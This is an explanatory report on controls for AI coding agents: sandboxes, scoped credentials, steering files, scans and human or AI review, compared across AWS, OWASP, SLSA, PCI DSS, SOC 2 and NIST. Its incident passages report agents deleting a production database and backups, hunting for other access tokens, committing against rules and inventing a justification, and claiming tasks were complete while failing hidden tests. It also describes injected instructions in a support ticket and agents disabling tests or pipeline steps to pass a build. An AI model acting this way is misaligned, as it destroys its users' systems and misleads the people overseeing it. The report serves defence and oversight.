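# Controls on AI coding agents at authoring and build time: automated checks, human sign-off and independent review

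## Coding agents, the path of a change, and three kinds of check

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes code changes with little step-by-step direction from a person. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro. A developer describes what the software should do, and the agent reads existing code, writes new code, runs it, fixes what fails and submits the result. Companies that use coding agents need controls, which are measures to keep faulty or harmful code out of the systems their customers use. Some controls are automated checks, and others require a person to approve the change.

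Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers approved that code, and Pichai did not separate agents' work from simpler code completion. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into its shared code in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026). The company's stock-market prospectus put Claude's share of code contributions in September above 90% but did not define a contribution, as Infobae noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, agents were opening more than 17 million proposed changes a month by June 2026, as Treude and Baltes (2026) report in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*. The podcast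 AI & I gives the same number for March.

### The path of one change

Suppose a company runs a website where customers file support tickets, and a developer wants to let them attach files. The developer asks a coding agent to add an upload endpoint that accepts PDFs and images of up to 10 megabytes. An endpoint is a server address to which other programs send requests, which in this case carry a file. The change is small, perhaps a hundred lines, but it lets strangers put data on the company's machines.

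The prompt opens a session, one continuous run of the agent. At the start, the agent loads the project's steering file, if there is one. This file holds standing instructions, such as a ban on passwords in the code, and usually has a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The AI model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, turns that text into actions by opening files, running commands in a terminal and calling outside tools. It often calls these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to databases, issue trackers and other services.

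The agent now works in the developer's editor or in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks its commands can reach. It searches the repository, the shared store of the project's code and history. To read incoming files, it adds a package of ready-made code from outside the company, which becomes a dependency of the program. It writes the endpoint, a few tests and a configuration file that creates cloud storage for the uploads. Whenever it saves a file, a hook, which is a command or prompt that runs automatically at a set moment, may start a linter, a program that flags malformed or suspicious code. Steering files, sandboxes and hooks are authoring-time controls, which act where the agent writes code, before it submits the change.

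When its tests pass, the agent makes a commit, a saved snapshot of the changes with an author's name and a message. The commit sits on a branch, a parallel version of the code that can be changed without affecting the main one. The agent then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge a set of changes from one branch into another. Reviewers can see and comment on the diff, the lines the change adds and removes. Treude and Baltes list five roles for a pull request: it groups changes for integration, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, records the reasons for them, shows who proposed and who approved them, and lets outsiders without write access contribute.

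Opening the pull request starts the pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests, scans and deploys code. The pipeline turns the source code into a runnable program and runs the project's whole test suite, including tests the agent never read. Scanners search for passwords and keys left in the code, packages with known vulnerabilities and unsafe storage settings. These are build-time controls, which act after the agent submits code and before it reaches production, the live system that customers use.

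A failed check doesn't block a merge on its own. Branch protection is a group of repository settings that block a merge until the required checks have passed and the required approvals are in place. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes settings that let a team require a certain number of approving reviews, or require approval from someone other than the person who pushed the latest change. The second requirement enforces a form of separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not also approve it. Once the conditions are met, someone merges the branch into the main code. After the pipeline deploys the new version, often to a test environment first, customers can upload files.

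Zed, which makes a code editor, turned off pull requests for its tool Delta, whose users review and integrate changes inside conversations with agents. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes to Delta's repository that way. Zed's approach is unusual. Treude and Baltes found a position on pull requests in 44 industry documents, and in 32 of them the position was to keep pull requests in some form.

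### What can go wrong on the way

The risks in AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a control framework from Amazon's cloud-computing business, run roughly in order of severity, with injected instructions at the top. On the upload endpoint, they could look like this:

- Text that the agent reads can carry injected instructions. A customer's ticket, pasted into the task as background, might contain a sentence telling the agent to copy the database password into a public comment. A language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data when both reach it in the same stream of text.
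- The agent may choose insecure defaults. It aims for code that works, and storage open to the whole internet works. So does an access key written straight into the source file.
- Dependencies can be bad or invented. The agent may pick an outdated package with a known vulnerability, or make up a package name, under which an attacker can then publish malicious code.
- An agent may have more access than it needs. With the developer's own credentials it could reach the production database, which this task does not require.
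- Plausible code can be wrong. It compiles, the linter finds nothing, and it still misuses a function or skips a permission check.
- Unrequested changes can creep in. Alongside the endpoint, the agent may reorganize neighboring files or disable an unreliable test, which makes the diff harder to review.

Speed makes all of these worse, because an agent can repeat one flawed pattern across many repositories before anyone spots it.

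### Three kinds of check

A rule-based check gives the same result whenever it runs on the same code with the same rules. Tests, linters and scanners for secrets are examples, and some frameworks call these checks "deterministic." On the upload change, a scanner compares the storage configuration with a rule that forbids public access. If the agent left the storage open, the scan fails and the pipeline stops, regardless of how busy the team is or how convincingly the agent describes its own work.

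An automated check works only if somebody can state its condition as a rule. A program can compare recorded fields to check whether a change has an owner, or whether the model that wrote it is on an approved list. As Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*, it cannot check in the same way whether the code matches a requirement written in prose. Test suites are also limited, because a suite will pass if the agent has disabled the one test that would have failed.

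In a model-judged check, usually AI code review, an AI model gives the verdict. These checks are also commonly called "non-deterministic" because the same model may return different verdicts on the same code. Here, a reviewing model reads the developer's request alongside the diff. It reports that the endpoint checks that the sender has logged in but not that the ticket belongs to them, so any customer can attach files to anyone's ticket. A general-purpose scanner would probably pass this code because it contains no forbidden pattern. The flaw is a missing line, and recognizing that it should be there requires understanding the endpoint's purpose.

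A model reviewing code can miss bugs too. Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review by Claude would have stopped roughly one in three of them before production and missed the rest, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Catching a third is still a substantial gain, because all of those bugs had passed the existing checks.

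Human sign-off is a named person's decision to accept a change or an action, and the system waits for that decision before proceeding. A comment that the author can ignore is review, not sign-off. For the upload endpoint, someone might have to decide whether to launch before the company has a virus scanner for incoming files, or how long to keep attachments when some of them will be photographs of passports. Scanners and models can supply facts for that decision, but a person has to accept the risk on the company's behalf and answer for it afterward.

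However, a person's approval does not guarantee that the code is correct. AWS treats human review as a secondary control on top of the rule-based gates, reasoning that reviewers are inconsistent and miss things. People who have to approve too often also develop approval fatigue, becoming less attentive until they approve by reflex. One way to address this is to sort changes into risk tiers, based on what could go wrong, that set how much human approval each change needs. A spelling correction on a help page might merge on automated checks alone, but an endpoint that accepts files from strangers should also need a person's approval.

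### Why controls built for human authors come under strain

Most of these controls are older than coding agents, and they assume an author who remains available to explain the change. A commit names a person, so a reviewer can ask that person what they meant, and an auditor can ask again a year later. Kainan and Hershman argue that an agent's session leaves no such person to ask once it ends. Suppose an investigator discovers that the upload endpoint trusts whatever file type the sender declares. The commit may name the developer, but the developer only typed one sentence and accepted the result. Any reasons for trusting the declared type came up in the session. Asking the agent again is little help, because the same request can take a different path on the next run.

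The harness may well have kept a transcript, but it helps only if the investigator can find it from the commit. A provenance record includes that link and stores which system, session and person produced and approved a change. Kainan and Hershman designed the record they call for, and they work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software. People who write code also quit and forget, so the difference between them and agents is one of degree, but a team can usually reach the colleague who wrote last month's code.

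Older controls also depend on people being able to read what comes in. Writing a change used to take enough effort to limit how many arrived, and the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, cited the loss of that limit when they restricted outside contributions. Reviewers' inability to keep up was the most common problem in the wider set of 50 documents that Treude and Baltes examined, appearing in 35 of them. Each change may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people did 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

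*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest look at what happens inside a company. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Much of the remaining human review also became thinner, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

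Quality did not visibly drop. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did follow-up fixes. He and colleagues read this only as evidence against a sudden decline, since both measures miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. They also regard the firm, which paid for AI tools without usage limits, as an unusually favorable site.

In their data, the median reviewer left written comments in about three reviews a month both before and after the surge, while the same reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. This matters for the design of controls because more computing power allows more scans and AI reviews, but written human comments at this firm did not increase with the number of pull requests. Some teams have responded by changing what people look at. The Anthropic engineers quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts still review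 every change to their system, but they now check the change's intent instead of reading it line by line.

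## How published frameworks divide the controls

Teams that adopt coding agents can start from published lists of controls. AWS wrote its framework specifically for coding agents. OWASP, a nonprofit whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security, has drafted requirements for AI-assisted coding. Auditors and customers also hold companies to more general rules on who may approve a change, such as the payment card industry's security standard. These documents overlap a good deal. They disagree mainly over whether a person must look at every change an agent makes.

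### The AWS framework

AWS addresses its framework to application security teams and presents it as independent of any tool or cloud provider, though the worked examples use Amazon's products. The framework has nine controls in two "pillars," one for the developer's editor (an integrated development environment, or IDE) and one for the pipeline. AWS tags each control as deterministic (D), non-deterministic (ND), human (H) or a combination. AWS's post is undated, but AWS's *Tag* page for risk management listed it by July 31, 2026.

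| Pillar | Control | What AWS asks for | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoring time | Context as a security control | The security team writes standing rules in a steering document, which every developer's agent loads | ND |
| Authoring time | Specifications as scope boundaries | A reviewed specification fixes what must change and what must not, before the agent writes code | ND |
| Authoring time | Controlled tool access | Each MCP server offers only the tools the agent needs and has its own limited credential; the team keeps a list of reviewed servers | D + ND |
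| Authoring time | IDE code scanning | Security problems show up in the editor while the developer and agent still have the full context | D |
| Authoring time | Hooks | Linters and scanners run when a file is saved; a prompt to compare the work with the specification runs when the task ends | D + ND |
| Build time | Layered security scanning | Scans for secrets, insecure code, vulnerable dependencies and unsafe infrastructure settings run in sequence; a critical finding fails the build | D |
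| Build time | Quality gates | Thresholds turn scan results into a stop or a go; exceptions need documented approval | D |
| Build time | AI-assisted review | A model screens every pull request for departures from the specification, unrequested changes and insecure patterns | ND |
| Build time | Human-in-the-loop review | A person approves most pull requests, with the scan results and the model's findings at hand | ND + H |

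The ND tag covers steering documents as well as model-judged checks. A steering document makes secure code more likely by instructing the agent, but it doesn't evaluate the code, and the agent may ignore it. AWS therefore pairs steering with rule-based gates that block non-compliant code, such as the scan for public storage on the upload endpoint.

Only the last control is tagged H, but the framework leaves more work to people than that, so a company that plans its reviewers' time from the tags alone will plan too little. People also have to review the specification before the agent starts, vet the MCP servers on the list, and approve exceptions when a scan blocks a release. Agents ask for permission before they use a tool, and AWS advises against the Kiro setting that grants every request automatically. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers run their agents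 with automatic acceptance turned on, so the agent works with the developer's full permissions and little oversight.

AWS places human approval at two points. After the security scans, a reviewer considers whether the change is correct and does what the business needs. After the integration tests, which run the parts of the system together, have passed, a person gives final sign-off before deployment to production. Security-sensitive code and unfamiliar logic need a deeper review and a second reviewer, so the upload endpoint would need both.

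The same controls also appear in a table by stage, with a deterministic and a non-deterministic entry for each:

- Before the agent generates code, the deterministic entry is the loading of steering files. The non-deterministic entry is what those files and the specification contain. A program can confirm that the agent loaded a file but not that the agent will obey it.
- After generation, hooks run a linter, a formatter, a type checker and a scan for secrets. Further prompts have the agent check its own finished task.
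- At the pull request, scanners examine the source code, dependencies and infrastructure settings, while a model screens for changes outside the task.
- Before deployment, the pipeline runs the full set of scans, integration tests and policy checks, and a model assists the human approvers.
- After deployment, which lies outside both pillars, monitoring software watches for anomalies and a model helps to sort incidents.

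The table has no column for people, although AWS describes human judgment as the final layer.

AWS argues against sending every change to a person because doing so causes approval fatigue, which it calls consent fatigue. It would reserve people for risk decisions that neither rules nor models can make. AWS still asks for human approval on "most pull requests," but adds that lower-risk ones "might be eligible for agent-assisted or fully automated approval as tooling matures." Its passage on AI review is stricter and leaves the merge decision with a human, with no exception for low-risk changes. A team can cite AWS in support of automatic merging only for some low-risk changes.

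AWS recommends that a company starting out adopt steering documents and specifications first, as the highest impact for the least effort, and pipeline scans second. It gives no measurements to support that order or to show how much any of the nine controls achieves. A team that has no scanners yet might sensibly start with the scans, because AWS itself says that steering guarantees nothing and that the gates block bad code.

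### The OWASP appendix

OWASP's requirements for AI-assisted coding are in an appendix to its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of testable security requirements. The standard has three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP advises aiming for at least this level in most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other settings where a company expects sophisticated attacks.

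Most of the standard covers the security of products that contain AI. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an account of the release by Beard, a consultant at the assurance firm LRQA, highlights the chapter on agents, which includes human approval for high-impact actions and a way to shut an agent off. Appendix C instead covers the use of AI tools to write software of any kind.

A partly translated Japanese edition includes the text of the appendix as *付録 C* ("Appendix C"). This edition appears to reflect a draft, because its preface, OWASP's *序文*, describes 14 requirement chapters, while the released version 1.0 has 12. A team that wants to cite one of the requirements below to an auditor should first find it in its own copy of 1.0. It should also cite the version with the requirement number, as OWASP recommends, because the numbers can change.

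The draft appendix has ten groups of requirements, AC.1 to AC.10, each with one requirement per level. AC.4 covers the validation of AI-generated code. Level 1 requires human review of all such code (AC.4.1). Level 2 requires automated scans of every pull request that includes AI-generated code, and serious findings must block the merge (AC.4.2). Level 3 requires tests with many generated inputs to demonstrate security-critical behavior, such as authorization. For the upload endpoint, that could mean sending thousands of generated requests and checking that none attaches a file to another customer's ticket.

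This order is nearly the reverse of AWS's. OWASP's level 1 requires a person to review the code but doesn't require a scanner that can block a merge, while AWS starts with scanners and adds human review. AWS's order is more practical for agents because scans, unlike reviewers, can keep pace with the number of changes. A company at level 1 that uses coding agents should adopt AC.4.2 early.

AC.7 covers infrastructure and pipeline files. At level 1, a company identifies and tracks the files that AI wrote. At level 2, those files need "appropriate review and approval prior to execution," and at level 3 they need security checks at least as strict as those for application code. In the upload example, AC.7 would apply to the configuration file that creates the storage. It would also apply if the agent edited the pipeline definition, which deserves more caution than ordinary code because it determines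 which checks run. An agent trying to get a failing build to pass could delete the failing step, so level 3 seems late to start requiring checks as strict as those for application code. AC.7.2 also doesn't specify whether a person must do the "appropriate review," unless one takes the "code" in AC.4.1 to include configuration files.

AC.8 covers self-approval. At level 1, autonomous agents "cannot approve, merge, sign, or deploy artifacts that they have generated." (Signing software means attaching a cryptographic mark that can be used to verify its origin.) At level 2, agents have identities and permissions that prevent them from promoting their own work, for example from a test environment to production. At level 3, a company separates the duties of generating, reviewing, approving and deploying a change.

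A company can enforce AC.8.1 without anyone judging the code, by denying the agent's account permission to merge. The agent needs its own account for this to work, since a repository cannot distinguish an agent using the developer's login from the developer. The control's wording also leaves a gap, because it bars an agent only from approving code that the same agent generated. A second agent could approve the change, even if both run on the same model. AWS partly addresses this by advising that the agent that wrote the code should not review it, and that the reviewer should run on a different model where practical, because two sessions of one model can share blind spots.

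The other groups mostly cover preparation and records. A company documents when and how its developers use AI tools (AC.1), assesses the threats each tool poses (AC.2) and forbids secrets in prompts (AC.3). It logs prompts and responses with the identifier of the resulting commit (AC.5), and it lets developers flag unsafe suggestions (AC.6). AC.9 and AC.10 require provenance records, and at level 3 the company rejects a change whose record is incomplete.

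At level 3, AC.1 also requires comparing AI-generated code with a human-only baseline on measures such as vulnerability density. A company could use the result to justify relaxing or tightening its reviews. However, a company whose agents write nearly all its code will soon have no recent human-only code for the baseline.

### Whether an AI can count as the reviewer

The *Source* requirements of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification for protecting software against tampering, have four levels. A company must use version control at Level 1, preserve a reliable history of changes at Level 2, and continuously enforce its technical controls at Level 3. At Level 4, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. The definition of a trusted person begins "A human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes," so an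 AI reviewer cannot be one of the two.

The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. A change that a coding agent uploads from its own account therefore needs two human reviewers, while the same code uploaded by a developer under their own name needs only one. This gives a company that wants to save reviewers' time a reason to let agents work under developers' names, which makes it harder to prove later who did what.

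SLSA Level 4 approval also applies only to the final revision. If an agent pushes a fix in response to a reviewer's comment, somebody has to review the fix too, even if a reviewer had already approved the pull request.

The one exception to two-party review is that an organization may let a "trusted robot" merge changes that two people have not reviewed. The examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, and bots that move code between repositories. The robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. A general coding agent is a poor fit because whoever writes its prompt, or plants text where the agent will read it, influences what it produces, even if a company tightly controls its program. An agent that does one narrow job, such as raising version numbers, fits better. Even then, the exception only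 waives the two reviews and does not let the robot approve other changes as a trusted person.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to companies that handle card data, is more permissive. It requires a company to review its custom software before release. WithPCI's *6.2.3 Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released*, which reproduces the requirement from version 4.0.1, allows "manual or automated processes, or a combination of both." An AI reviewer could satisfy this, but it would have to check the code against secure coding guidelines and look for existing and emerging vulnerabilities, and the company would have to make the corrections before release.

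The conditions are stricter for manual reviews. Under the next requirement, in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know secure coding and how to review code. Management must then approve the release, and the approver must be formally accountable for release control and be neither the author nor the reviewer. Oddly, a company that relies entirely on automated review takes on these conditions only if it adds a human reviewer.

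It is also unclear who the "originating code author" is when a coding agent writes the code. If the agent counts as the author, then the developer who prompted it is a different individual and could review the result. That would fit the requirement's wording but defeat its purpose, which is to have someone new to the code look for errors. A cautious company would treat both the agent and the developer as authors and ask a colleague to review. The requirement's accompanying guidance describes code review as tiring and most effective in small amounts, and recommends monitoring reviewers' workload.

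Many software companies give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses the company's controls. The auditor uses the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Criterion CC8.1 covers changes, and Cloudaware's *CC8.1 The entity authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves* takes its title from the criterion's wording, in which "the entity" is the company. The criterion names no reviewer and does not require the approver to be independent of the author, so its text does not rule out approval by an AI. In practice, much depends on how the company has described its own controls. If its policy is that a second engineer approves every change, an auditor who sees that an AI approved one instead has found a departure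 from that policy. A company with such a policy should rewrite it before automating approvals.

NIST, the US standards agency, leaves more to the organization in its Secure Software Development Framework. Under practice PW.7 of version 1.1, the organization decides whether to use code review, in which a person looks at the code, code analysis, in which tools do, or both. AI review counts as code analysis, not code review, and can be sufficient if the organization so decides. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft revision published for comment on December 17, 2025, with the final version planned for the end of March 2026. It adds two practices, on process improvement and reliable software updates, and neither concerns who reviews code.

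*P.4.1 Security code review* in P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply-chain risk, is closer to OWASP's position. It calls for peer review of both AI-generated code and code written by people in the company. It describes automated tools as a useful supplement, but manual review by another programmer as "essential for finding vulnerabilities injected with malicious intent."

The table compares the main rules. "Independence" here means that whoever decides must be someone, or something, other than the author.

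| Control | Where it acts | Who decides | Is independence required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: steering, specifications, tool access, editor scans and hooks | Editor | Rules and models; a person reviews the specification | No |
| AWS: scans and quality gates | Pipeline | Rules; a person approves exceptions | Not specified |
| AWS: AI-assisted review | Pull request | A model reports; a person decides on the merge | Yes: another agent, and a different model where practical |
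| AWS: human review | After the scans and before deployment | A person, for most changes | Not specified; a second reviewer for high-risk code |
| Appendix C, AC.4.1: review of AI-generated code | Before merge or deployment | A person, always | Not specified |
| Appendix C, AC.4.2: blocking scans | Pull request | Rules | Not specified |
| Appendix C, AC.7.2: infrastructure and pipeline files | Before the files run | An "appropriate" reviewer | Not specified |
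| Appendix C, AC.8.1: no self-approval | Approval, merge, signing and deployment | Anyone but the agent that made the change | Yes |
| SLSA Level 4: two-party review | Before a change enters a protected branch | Two trusted persons | Yes: two different people |
| SOC 2 CC8.1: change management | Throughout a change | The company | No |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3: review before release | Before release | People, tools or both | No |
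| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1: manual review | Before release | A reviewer, then management | Yes: author, reviewer and manager all differ |
| NIST PW.7: code review or analysis | During development | People, tools or both | Not specified |

### Whether a person must review every change

OWASP's requirement AC.4.1 calls for a human reviewer even when an agent has only corrected a typo on a help page. AWS's framework could eventually allow the same correction to merge on automated checks alone. The two conflict mainly over changes that no person sees, because AC.4.1 sets no minimum depth for the review and AWS accepts a lighter review for low-risk changes. A person who takes a quick look at each small correction would therefore satisfy both.

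The best argument for OWASP's rule is that it helps against hostile changes. An agent that has followed an injected instruction is much like a malicious employee, and P-SSCRM relies on manual review for that kind of threat. Automatic merging also depends on sorting changes by risk, so an attacker will try to get a harmful change classed as low-risk, perhaps by hiding it in a file that the company treats as documentation. Having people review every change removes that opportunity. The rule is also easier to audit, because an auditor can check that each merged change in a sample had a human reviewer without assessing whether the company judged its risk correctly.

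AWS's own text contains another point in OWASP's favor. Reviewers learn agents' strengths and weaknesses by reading the code agents write, and AWS notes that these keep changing as models improve. A team that stops reading routine changes stops learning this about the work it has chosen to trust the agent with.

But reviewers have limited attention. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, reviewers responded to the surge with more silent approvals, not more written comments. If the firm had required review of the changes that no person looked at, it would probably have got more silent approvals. It would then have met AC.4.1 on paper, but people would have read little more code than before.

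AC.4.1 also applies only to AI-generated code, which made more sense when such code was a small part of the total. Where agents write most of the code, the rule nearly amounts to requiring human review of everything. It also requires a company to know which code is AI-generated. That is hard to determine when a developer has edited an agent's draft, and a developer in a hurry has a reason not to mention the agent. A company that adopts the rule would do better to apply it to all changes.

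AWS has the stronger case when a rule can establish that a change is harmless, for example because it alters only help-page text. Neither the agent's own description of the change nor another model's assessment that it looks safe is enough to establish this. A company that cannot yet write such rules, or whose scanners cannot yet block a merge, is safer following OWASP's requirement.

A company's other commitments may determine whether it can use automated approval. SOC 2, PCI DSS and NIST's framework allow it if the company's own policies do. SLSA Level 4 allows it only under a narrow exception for trusted robots, so a company that has promised its customers that level needs two people to agree to every other change to a protected branch.

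## Setting the controls where the agent writes code

Whichever framework a company chooses, the first controls to set up are the ones that apply to the agent before it submits anything. They range in strength from steering files, which contain instructions for the agent, to sandboxes, which make some behavior impossible. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) borrows a distinction between three approaches from Consort, a framework for coding agents. A team can rely on persuasion, through instructions that the model may ignore, plan the work in detail and trust the agent to follow the plan, or run checks that the agent cannot edit. Few teams' configuration files go beyond persuasion. In a survey of 10,008 repositories that the paper cites, fewer than 1% of agents' configuration files declared permission boundaries.

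The table takes the controls in the order in which a team would set them up.

| Control | Enforced or instructed? | What it stops | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network limits | Enforced | Commands that reach files, machines or websites outside the task | Too tight: commands fail and developers complain. Too loose: an unexpected connection in a log, if anyone reads it |
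| Scoped tools and credentials | Enforced | Damage to systems the task doesn't involve | The agent succeeds at something it should have had no access to |
| Steering file | Instructed | Bad habits, most of the time | Code that breaks a written rule, often late in a long session |
| Reviewed specification | Instructed, unless a program compares it with the changes | Wrong targets and unrequested changes | Changed files that the specification doesn't mention |
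| Scanning in the editor | A rule finds the problem, but the warning alone stops nothing | Known insecure patterns and vulnerable packages | The pipeline finds problems that the editor should have caught |
| Hooks | Enforced, for the actions they match | Particular edits or commands | Often no sign at all, because a broken hook lets everything through |

### The sandbox, the tools and the credentials

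A sandbox comes first because it works regardless of what the agent attempts or why. To build the upload endpoint, the agent needs the repository, a test database with made-up tickets and the package registry, but nothing else on the developer's laptop. OWASP's cheat sheet recommends a container, a virtual machine or a short-lived cloud workspace, with limits on outgoing connections and computing resources. It also recommends keeping the agent away from SSH keys, which log a developer in to other machines, and from cloud account settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no network access by default. The agent names the hosts a command needs, and approval opens those hosts for that command only.

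If malicious instructions in a support ticket lead the agent to try to send the database password to an attacker's server, the sandbox blocks the connection. But the sandbox doesn't check the code the agent writes, so it won't catch an endpoint that lets any customer write to anyone's ticket.

The main drawback of a sandbox is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuration. If a team skimps on this work, the sandbox will block legitimate commands and developers will want to turn it off.

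Credentials matter just as much. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an incident at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. An agent was reportedly working on the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it deleted the company's production database and the backups. Ji and colleagues blame an instruction that didn't enforce the intended scope. A credential that worked only on staging would have prevented the deletion, however vague the instruction.

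OWASP recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. For MCP servers, it also recommends storing a copy of each tool's definition, because a server can change what a tool does after a team has approved it. Secrets belong outside the project folder, because listing a file in .gitignore only tells the version-control system to skip it and doesn't hide it from the agent.

Agents sometimes go looking for credentials. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. It is also easy to leave a credential within an agent's reach by mistake. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested coding agents in a purpose-built container, and the test software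 left four AI vendors' keys in every agent's environment. One run printed all four, although no run used a key for another agent's vendor.

### Steering files

Here is a steering rule for the upload project, written to go into CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md:

> Never write a password, key or token into a file. Code must read credentials from environment variables, and tests must use the value `dummy`. If a task seems to need a real credential, stop and ask.

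The rule gives the agent something to do instead, which a scanner can't, but it is only a request. Dhuri tested such requests by giving four agents small programming tasks, with and without a 278-word rules file, and scoring the results with hidden tests. Three agents did about equally well either way. The fourth, Codex CLI, scored 99.0% without the file and 67.7% with it. The file's rule to do exactly what the task asks conflicted on these tasks with its rule to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognize a repeated request. Codex CLI added the keys. In 11 of its 36 steps, it then reported the task complete with all tests passing. Its own tests did pass, but in those steps it failed more than half of the hidden ones. Dhuri wrote the hidden tests on the view that the task comes first, which is partly a matter of opinion. Still, a team should test a new steering rule on a few real tasks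 before giving it to every developer.

Dhuri also set up boundaries, such as a server address marked off limits and an over-powerful access token left in the repository. A rule-based gate stood between the agents and a mock service. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. Without a gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, all with a neutral text in place of the rules. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate at these boundaries, so the study shows that the gate works but not how useful the file is on its own. One small hint in the file's favor is that in all five runs without the rules, one agent used the token it had found, while the token never reached the service in the five runs with them.

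Users report many failures in everyday work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists complaints about Claude Code. One user's steering file forbade commits, but the agent committed anyway and then invented a justification. Another user saw it drop rules as a long session filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A third had more than 30 pages of rules, and the agent still kept editing infrastructure files without permission.

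Agents can also fail by following outdated instructions, which is easier to miss. In 320 runs that Abdo and Brom cite, two agents followed an outdated instruction file rather than the existing code in 90.1% of the choices for which nobody had added a correction. Teams therefore need to delete outdated rules. OWASP recommends that teams treat a steering file as security-critical configuration and require explicit approval for every change, including the agent's own, because whoever edits the file influences every later session.

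### A specification that lists what must not change

A steering file covers every task, and a specification covers one. For the upload endpoint it could be this short:

- Add the upload endpoint, its tests, its storage configuration and one package for reading files.
- Accept PDFs and images of up to 10 megabytes, and only from the customer who owns the ticket.
- Do not change the login code, other endpoints, existing tests, pipeline files or the steering file.

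There is some evidence for including the third line, though it may look redundant. Abdo and Brom describe a pilot by Qu and colleagues, who ran Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 pairs of harmless tasks. When the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorized and what was out of scope, the agent never acted outside the request. When the researchers removed only that statement, the agent acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs. The size of the effect is still uncertain because this was one small pilot with one model. Longer lists also work less well. On ANCHOR, a benchmark that gives agents many constraints per task, the best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints but met all of them in only 19.0% of tasks.

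A specification should also name its target exactly. Ji and colleagues took 69 routine operations, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague. They ran these 2,208 prompts on five combinations of agent and model. Depending on the combination, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted hit the wrong object or went further than necessary. The benchmark is deliberately vague, so these rates don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work. An unclear target did the most damage, and signs that the action would affect a shared or production system did little to make the agents more cautious. An instruction like "Clean up the old branches" is therefore dangerous even when the agent can tell it is working in production.

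A program can enforce part of the specification by comparing the files an agent changed with the files the specification allows, but it matters who runs the program.

### A gated workflow in seven projects

Abdo and Brom studied a workflow for Claude Code in which the agent mostly ran its own checks. Work went through six stages: decision record, specification, plan, task list, execution and archiving. A person had to approve each document before the next stage began. A separate reviewing agent, which could read files but not edit them, checked each document against a fixed list of defects. During execution, a main agent gave tasks one at a time to fresh agents, each with a list of the files it could change. After every block of tasks, the main agent compared the size and modification time of all files in the project folder with an inventory from the start of the round. Any change that no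 task had declared was supposed to stop the work.

The study covers nine pieces of work in seven projects from September and October 2026. The authors did all of it themselves, and five of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a research paper rather than software. The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks.

The automatic check flagged 11 of 247 blocks. Six flags came from a file-syncing program that had touched the folder, and most of the others came from changes the authors had requested midway or from a build command that rewrote files. Only one came from an agent working on a task. The agent had run an unrequested syntax check and left cache files behind. Work stopped in four of the 11 cases, three times because of the syncing program and once because of the cache files.

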